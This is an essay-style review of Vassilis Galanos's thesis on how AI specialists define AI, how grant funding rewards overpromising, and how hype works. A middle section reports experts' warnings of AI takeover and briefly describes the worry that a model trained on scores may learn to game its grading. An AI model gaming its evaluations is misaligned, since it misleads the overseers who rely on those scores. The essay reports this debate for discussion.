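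Distance from AI is probably only one of several influences on people's views of it. Alongside it, *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes how much people know, how the media present AI, and whether they have a specific application or AI in general in mind. This is a proposal rather than a measurement, but it would explain how the same person can be confident about medical software and fearful of AI as a whole.

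### What the specialists say AI is

Calling for AI experts assumes that we know what AI is. Galanos asked every interviewee to define it while pretending to know nothing about the subject, and chapter 4 quotes 12 of the answers under punning pseudonyms. Some younger researchers had never thought about the question, while some senior ones smiled and said that nobody had asked them that for decades.

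Those willing to describe AI described it differently. A pioneer of theorem proving, the writing of programs that construct logical proofs, said that AI was about understanding intelligence and consciousness. He found it ironic that machine learning researchers, who had kept their distance from AI in the 1980s, were now taking it over. A specialist in self-driving vehicles said that AI, like biology, is a field of study, so he never talks about "an AI". A construction engineer, who had to learn machine learning because so many of the papers he reviewed for journals used it, called AI a vision and machine learning the way people work towards it. A researcher in marine robotics said that AI, without its charm, was an algorithm that adjusts parameters until it approximates a function.

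Others refused to define AI, for different reasons. A virtual reality researcher whom Galanos calls Dalia Virtualia said that intelligence is a social label, not a scientific one. Five hundred years ago, she said, anyone who could do long division belonged to the world's elite, but now that computers do it millions of times a second, nobody is impressed. A computer vision researcher defined her own speciality in one sentence but admitted she didn't know how to define AI. A swarm roboticist thought the label didn't matter as long as the work was interesting and produced something. A specialist in fluid robotics gave the most cynical answer, saying that the names of disciplines are tribalism and that academics succeed by becoming chief of a tribe.

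Galanos drew the line between the two groups, and it is rather blurred. One of the specialists placed under "definable AI" began by saying that definitions are very difficult to give. Still, the answers vary strikingly for 12 people who mostly worked at one centre, and this variation could have practical effects. A researcher in autonomous vehicles first described AI as reasoning about what the senses report, then remembered that a chess program has no senses. Galanos suggests that if this researcher advised a research council, more money might go to research on sensing.

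This disagreement makes it hard to exclude outsiders. A physicist can reject an amateur theory of gravitational waves by pointing to the mathematics and instruments that everyone in the field has to master, but AI has no agreed equivalent. If AI is the study of intelligence, philosophers and psychologists have as good a claim to speak about it as programmers, and if it is a vision, novelists do too. Galanos says AI researchers encouraged outsiders in the early 1990s by presenting their field as all-encompassing, and called for boundaries only after futurists, journalists and politicians had joined in. He concludes that nobody can say who has the right to question AI, because its founders gave it such a wide scope.

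That goes too far for specific claims. The researcher who couldn't define AI could define computer vision. If a company says its software recognises faces, it is fairly clear who can check. The vagueness mostly protects people, including specialists, who make statements about "AI" in general.

### Left out of policy, or staying out

Galanos recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking, but it isn't clear that they want to take part. The thesis reports that specialists acknowledge they have little say in decisions about their own work, yet show little will to influence them. The supporting analysis was in the policy material that Galanos cut and turned into a separate manuscript, so readers of the thesis can't judge this finding from interview extracts, as they can the definitions. Chapter 7 contrasts today's researchers with the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, who campaigned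 in the 1980s against harmful uses of their work, but it also says that AI researchers are eager to join discussions of AI's social implications.

Experts who stay silent are not necessarily indifferent. Yann LeCun, one of those who answered Kissinger, wrote that serious scientists avoid speculating about the future to protect their credibility. People in the industry have also acted when faced with a specific decision. In 2018 about 3,100 people signed a petition by Google employees against Project Maven, a military contract for AI that could identify targets from drones, and the company eventually gave up the contract.

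A panel of specialists would also have blind spots. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees at the field's main machine learning conference in 2016. She said she did not fear machines taking over the world but worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community". A government that consulted only the most senior specialists might not have heard from Joy Buolamwini, who was still a master's student when she showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked badly on darker-skinned women.

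By 2023 some observers had the opposite complaint to Galanos's. Responding to a US Senate hearing dominated by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Mittelsteadt (2023) argued in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that policy led solely by technologists will not work as intended. Regulators still struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more (von Knebel, *Bridging the Expertise Gap*), so a legislature can hear from many experts without employing anyone who can check their claims.

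### When the people who build AI give the warning

The complaint about credentials is limited, because a warning from someone who has never written code may still be true. The speaker's inexperience is only a reason to ask where the warning came from. Galanos declines to judge AI's promises, but one passage of chapter 3 accuses AI specialists of offering to protect their funders' audiences from "an imaginary enemy and created threat". A history of who made and repeated claims about AI can't establish that the enemy is imaginary.

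The complaint has also become much weaker since 2023, because leading specialists have given such warnings themselves. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. At the same event Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to back an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. If a government now followed Galanos's advice and consulted the experts, some of them would raise existential risk.

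Specialists disagree about this. In 2023, according to an article on The Living Library, LeCun called the fears "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said there was no more evidence for them than in 1950. The dispute is now largely among people who know the technology, and the idea of the expanding expert can't settle it.

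Galanos changed this approach after the thesis. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a later talk at Edinburgh, Galanos still says that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming, but also discusses Hinton, who clearly has that knowledge. Galanos places Hinton in a rivalry between symbolic AI researchers and neural network researchers. Symbolic AI researchers, who program explicit rules and remember earlier funding cuts, have often criticised talk of existential risk and dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. Neural network researchers used to avoid the name "AI" but took it up again once their methods succeeded. Galanos suggests that Hinton's return to the label, together with his role in the media, helped make neural networks synonymous with AI and so shaped what European law regulates.

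This may well explain why some warnings get more attention than others, but we can't tell from it whether Hinton is right. Calling a risk "socially constructed" can mean that groups compete over how to describe it, which is true of every risk people discuss, including real ones.

The best argument on Galanos's side would apply the idea of the expanding expert to Hinton. Someone who knows how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily know how governments, companies and armies will behave over the next decade, and a forecast of AI takeover depends on all of them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, so plans based on distant forecasts are impractical, and public debate would do better to focus on harms that people can already identify.

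The best reply comes from the philosopher Price (2023), who points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people in aviation and other hazardous work follow a rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Uncertainty about the distant future is then a reason to keep looking, since nobody can safely ignore a catastrophe just because its probability is unknown. Price helped to found one of the institutes whose rise Galanos finds significant, and he doesn't build AI systems, but he doesn't need to build them to apply this rule.

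Somebody does have to judge how likely the failure is, and specialists can contribute something here that Hawking did not. Christiano worries that because training rewards a model for high scores, the model may learn to game the grading instead of helping people. Researchers can test whether models do this, but they are much less able to say whether it would end in a takeover. Three years is also much sooner than the distant future that *Noema* calls impractical to plan for.

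## How researchers use promises to win funding, and what the thesis concludes about hype

The specialists whom Galanos wants governments to consult also make promises, mostly when they apply for grants. The younger interviewees all accepted that an application needs certain promises to succeed. In chapter 5, Galanos relies mainly on people with at least 20 years' experience, because they could compare the current excitement with earlier periods of it.

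### Complaining about hype and adding to it

Many interviewees said that hype leads people to expect or fear more than anyone can build. Edmond Intelligendson (the names are all pseudonyms) said that people in almost every industry were expecting AI to solve their problems, "almost betting on it". He thought that if it let them down, they might move on to quantum computing or nuclear fusion. Douglas Medicliff, who uses neural networks to look for patterns in Parkinson's disease, blamed the comparison with the brain. He said people expected the networks to be as intelligent as animals, and lost interest when other methods turned out to be better for certain problems.

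Joseph Petrobotter, who owns a company that makes pet robots, said it started with robotic tables and chairs to avoid disappointing customers. A robot that looks like a person disappoints them if all it can do is make a cup of tea, but nobody expects anything of a table, so one that behaves like a robot seems like magic.

Researchers who apply for grants can't lower expectations so easily. Dalia Virtualia, the virtual reality researcher who called intelligence a social label, described a psychologist she worked with who wanted to use a desktop robot in schools with autistic children. His technical colleagues told him not to promise speech recognition, because the systems of the time couldn't cope with children's voices. But the university made him compete with six other applicants before he could submit the proposal, and the reviewers, who were social scientists, wouldn't let it through unless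 it promised speech interaction. Virtualia concluded that researchers "have to overpromise or they don't get funded".

This is probably the most useful story in the chapter because it reverses the usual picture of hype. The selectors asked for the exaggeration, while the enactor was trying to be accurate. The account comes only from Virtualia, and the reviewers may have had other doubts about the project, but it shows how a false promise can get into a proposal without anyone intending to deceive.

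Maurice Constructeur, the construction engineer, described a milder pressure to use the term AI. He said reviewers reject applicants who propose "traditional machine learning" and don't mention AI.

Aaron Auticous, who worked on AI during Britain's Alvey programme, defended bold forecasts. He called the founders' claims "motivational statements", meant to make listeners want to join in, which a carefully qualified version would not do. He warned that politicians mistake these statements for predictions and then feel cheated. The defence has some merit, but it is convenient for a forecaster who was wrong, since almost any failed prediction can be called encouragement afterwards. It also suits lectures better than grant applications, whose readers are deciding where to spend public money.

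### Exploration and exploitation

Galanos describes these mixed motives using two terms from the study of adaptation. In 1975 John Holland argued that living things have to balance exploration, acquiring new information and abilities, against exploitation, the efficient use of what they already have. James March applied the idea to organisations in 1991. An organisation that only explores uses up resources on experiments and ends up with too many undeveloped ideas, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a tolerable method and never find a better one.

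In chapter 6, "exploration" comes to mean curiosity-led research into the big questions about intelligence, and "exploitation" pursuing funding. This changes March's terms quite a lot, because his "exploitation" includes refining a method, which a researcher can do out of pure curiosity. A researcher can also pursue funding in order to explore.

Galanos partly allows for this by applying the distinction twice, once to what people study and once to how they pay for it. This gives four types:

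- Visionaries who want to advance the science and take money from any source.
- Visionaries who court government sponsors with grand claims. Galanos expects them to have to adapt, because reviewers are sceptical of promised breakthroughs.
- Practical researchers who carry techniques between universities and companies, and promise that their work will transfer.
- Practical researchers who build a niche and then persuade advisory committees that it deserves funding.

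Galanos says the types are not clear-cut, and the interviewees move between them. Medicliff wins grants for medical applications and pursues what interests him most in his spare time, with help from his doctoral students. Lloyd Fluidic, a microelectronics specialist who works across several disciplines, goes further and, by the thesis's definitions, exploits the funding system so that he can explore. His group tells funders it will do one thing and uses the money to do another.

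Geoffrey Hinton is the closest thing to a pure explorer in the chapter. When Allen Newell offered him a job at Carnegie Mellon University in 1981, Hinton said he didn't care about the salary, and later found he was earning about a third less than his colleagues.

### Promising "impact"

British research councils ask applicants to explain what practical difference, or "impact", their work will make. Otto Sensious, a senior specialist in computer vision, said this obliged him to be "kind of bullish". He thought the councils were under pressure too, because they have to show the government results, such as a spin-off company that employs forty people. He added that the pressure now reaches doctoral students, who find it harder to choose their own topics.

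Hardly anyone seems to check the promises afterwards. Virtualia said funders had once asked for final reports and tried to assess them, but lacked the staff to do it. A colleague who had evaluated such schemes told Galanos that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) accepted researchers' belief in the usefulness of their work in place of evidence. The council for the social sciences was much stricter. According to Fluidic, researchers receive the money as a block, with no checkpoints.

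Applicants who exaggerate are therefore rewarded and face little penalty, which puts cautious applicants at a disadvantage. Checking results could discourage exaggeration, but Fluidic's group can work on unfashionable science only because nobody checks. Wolfgang Swarmroboter, who works on swarms of robots, suggested paying institutions for good research they have already done. This would reward results over promises, but it would also favour institutions that have had money before. Galanos notes that the proposal is circular, since good research needs funding before it can be done.

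Galanos's interviews did not support his starting hypothesis that British explorers would look to Europe for money and exploiters to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the British research councils. Connie Converse, who works on conversational AI, did say that the European Research Council wanted visionary projects, while EPSRC, a part of UKRI, expected a realistic plan and some formulas. She preferred EPSRC, partly because its reviewers objected to overselling. But Virtualia found that the European Union had become cautious and keen on industry. Shengin Eering, a practical-minded researcher who came to the university from industry, got more of his money from Europe than from EPSRC. When Galanos asked about Brexit, which then threatened British access to European grants, Eering said he would go where the money was.

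They also disagreed about companies. Constructeur liked industrial funders because they behave like customers and come back if the work is good, although academics consider their money less prestigious. Paolo Oceanio-Marinetti, who works on marine robots a few doors away, was bored by entrepreneurs who thought they could solve a hard problem by buying parts and putting them together. Gerald Compulangus, who had left one of the two universities, said that rich American universities let people leave to start a company and hope for a donation later, whereas British ones can't afford to be so relaxed and make life harder for investors.

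### How seven technologies became eight

Galanos asked every interviewee why money for AI and robotics had returned. Most mentioned faster computers and more data, while one interviewee, Fluidic, told a story about a train.

A few years earlier, he said, a very senior colleague travelling by train from Edinburgh to London happened to sit next to David Willetts, the minister for universities and science. Willetts was working on a paper to advise the government on where to direct research money. It covered seven "great technologies" that underpinned Britain's position in the world, and by the time the train reached London, the colleague had persuaded him to add an eighth, robotics and AI. Fluidic called this a turning point. The research councils released money for the field, and the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund and other investments followed.

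Willetts published *Eight Great Technologies* in 2013 through the think tank Policy Exchange, and included robotics and autonomous systems among the eight. He wrote that he had chosen technologies that were scientifically important, that Britain excelled in, and that had identifiable commercial advantages. He also mentioned £1.5 billion of extra capital investment in science and promised that academics would keep a good deal of freedom to follow their curiosity.

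Galanos infers that the senior researcher knew what his colleagues needed. By appealing to the minister's grand expectations of the technology, the researcher protected the money for their more modest, grant-dependent work. More broadly, the episode shows that informal meetings can shape official policy. Galanos adds that the conversation mattered only because a research community was ready to use the money. He leaves open whether the two men met by chance.

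The inference about motive is a guess, since the thesis contains no interview with either man. Fluidic was repeating a colleague's account, and a researcher who tells friends that he changed a minister's mind may be exaggerating. Willetts's report didn't explicitly mention artificial intelligence, as Galanos points out, so at most the colleague got robotics onto the list. An early draft with seven technologies would resolve much of the doubt. Even if the story is true, the money might have come anyway, as Galanos concedes. Governments elsewhere were also investing in AI during the same decade.

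The train ride raises the question of how funding and fashion are related, and Galanos sets out two alternatives. Researchers' competing promises may determine what governments fund, so that money follows fashion, or governments may set priorities and researchers adapt to them, so that fashion follows money. The minister on the train is an example of the first, and Constructeur's applicant who has to say "AI" is an example of the second.

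Galanos answers that each shapes the other, and Fluidic gave a hypothetical example of how one person can do both. A research council asks respected scientists what it should fund. One of them recommends soft robotics and helps to word the call for proposals. The same scientist then applies and is very well placed to win. Galanos notes that the winners may also be the best researchers, since nobody can know what the losing applicants would have done.

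That answer is surely right, but it leaves open which influence is stronger. Someone could start by counting how many British proposals used the word "AI" each year before and after 2013.

### Three claims about hype

In the chapter 1 outline, Galanos says the thesis will end with "three core principles of technological hype", but these appear nowhere in the deposited text, where chapter 7 skips from section 7.1 to section 7.3. Galanos does make three general claims about hype in the later chapters, and these are probably close to what the missing section would have contained.

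One conclusion is that hype is constant and only its labels change. Eering told Galanos, "We always live in the world of hype," and compared new technical terms to calling a frozen tub of cream an ice cream. When Converse chose the title of her master's degree in 2000, she avoided "artificial intelligence" because it sounded old-fashioned. John McCarthy admitted in a televised debate in 1973 that he had invented the term when he was "trying to get money for a summer study". In the 2022 essay *Longitudinal Hype*, Galanos compared a 1955 book about robots with a 2018 book about AI and found strikingly similar themes.

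These examples show that labels change with the market, but not that the amount of hype stays the same, which nobody in the thesis measures. Constant hype also couldn't explain why AI funding rose after 2010. The claim that hype is constant makes sense only for technology as a whole, since Galanos also describes years in which AI had little hype.

Galanos also claims that hype moves between groups and technologies. The evidence is mostly historical. For example, excitement about the internet displaced excitement about AI around 2000. This pattern is easier to see afterwards than to predict. Some interviewees expected quantum computing to be next, and Galanos suggested virtual reality in a footnote, but the next wave of hype was about AI again, after ChatGPT came out.

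Galanos also claims that hype both harms and helps. It leads to complaints about false expectations and to the neglect of unfashionable research. As evidence that it helps, Galanos can cite Oceanio-Marinetti, who said he was "travelling this wave of positiveness". Enthusiasm for machine learning had got him money for basic research that he thought too far-fetched for any company to fund. Galanos adds that critics often judge a promise too early, before something useful has come out of it.

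This verdict is fair, although the thesis doesn't make the comparison needed to show that hype helps science. Oceanio-Marinetti's grant helped his project, but whether it helped science depends on what else the money could have funded. Perhaps another researcher with an equally good idea missed out on funding because it had the wrong label.

### Hype, facts and cycles

Galanos argues that hype has helped to shape what people accept as rational or factual, and so objects to treating it as the opposite of fact, as many people do. Gemma Milne, who published a book about hype in 2020, contrasts it with facts and rational thinking, although she agrees with Galanos that it can both create excitement about an innovation and hide social problems. Galanos also objects that sorting claims into true and false doesn't explain where hype comes from or what it does in a laboratory.

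The second objection is good. The first goes too far, because the thesis's best example depends on the contrast. The psychologist's colleagues knew that speech recognition didn't work on children, and the reviewers wanted him to promise it anyway. If his colleagues hadn't known this, his story would be an ordinary disagreement about how ambitious a project should be. Other social scientists still find the contrast useful. An article on the website of 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, quotes the health data expert Jessica Morley, who wants optimism about AI in Britain's National Health Service "tempered with realism".

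Galanos also rejects the hype cycle, the popular curve on which expectations for a technology rise to a peak, fall into disillusionment and settle at a productive level. In Chapter 7, Galanos calls it as reductionist as the idea that technology progresses in a straight line. The curve may fit something narrow, such as navigation systems, but "AI" has referred to too many different things for one curve to fit. Yet the abstract of a public talk, *Artificial Intelligence Between Hopes and Horrors* (2025), still describes AI's history as "full of hype and disillusionment cycles". In a seminar at Bristol the same year, Galanos (2025) proposed the word "hybernetics" for a history of many entangled stories that feed back into one another, which is closer to the argument of the thesis.

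### From research grants to private investors

The interviews are good evidence that British academics feel pressure to exaggerate, but they don't reliably show how much academics do so. Most of the interviewees worked at one centre, and they were describing their own motives. Some of their admissions are believable because they are unflattering, as when Fluidic says that his group spends grants on other work. But people can also feign cynicism, and the thesis doesn't compare anyone's application with what the project delivered.

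The larger difficulty is that Chapter 6 is mainly about public grants, while the money now comes from private investors. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has raised many billions of dollars from them, compared with the £1.5 billion of extra money for science in Willetts's report.

Private investors also seem to follow fashion, judging by Evan Replicautious's account. In 2007 and 2008, he and his colleagues struggled to interest rich investors in a fund run by AI. He said that ten years later anyone with AI in their business plan could get funding "at the drop of ...", though he admitted he was exaggerating somewhat.

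But investors have different reasons from research councils for believing a promise. An investor who sells in time can profit from an idea that becomes fashionable and then fails, whereas a research council gains nothing. Investors can also keep checking on a company and refuse it more money, which makes them more like Constructeur's customers than the funder that gave Fluidic its block grant.

Funding for work on general intelligence has also changed. In chapter 6, the people who want to build or understand general intelligence are short of money, and their income comes from small applications. In February 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and Beyond", about machines with general intelligence. Bareis (2026) discusses it in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became hyped. Companies that aim to build such machines now raise more money than any British research council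 could offer. So the finding that curiosity about the big questions goes unfunded probably no longer holds, but people probably still adjust their promises to whoever has the money.

In *Eleven Theses on Technological Hype as Capital*, Galanos (2025) treats hype as a kind of currency and a form of capital in markets that depend on speculation. In *Hype Not Noise*, Pollock and Williams similarly suggest that hype has become part of the infrastructure of innovation.

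Galanos has also helped to make hype a research subject of its own, as a co-founder of the Hype Studies group. Its members called for a new field at a conference in 2024 and planned another in Barcelona for September 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Future Fatigue*. Galanos and Belsunces (2025) said in *Critical Hype Studies* that the field was growing but had no unified approach. Milne has since co-authored *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), which calls hype "a central force" in how people imagine and bring about the future. Galanos is also writing a book with James K. Stewart, *Internet, AI and Society*, according to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Vassilis Galanos*.

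Some of the group are harsher than the thesis. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025), in *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, call hype a deliberate project that often benefits elites. According to the introduction to Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, a 2026 discussion with members of the group, the trillions invested in AI both require hype and increase it. The description of hype as a deliberate project plausibly fits a company's publicity before a share sale, but it doesn't fit the case of the psychologist and his desktop robot. In that case, a handful of academics produced a false promise because each wanted a worthwhile project to look ambitious enough.
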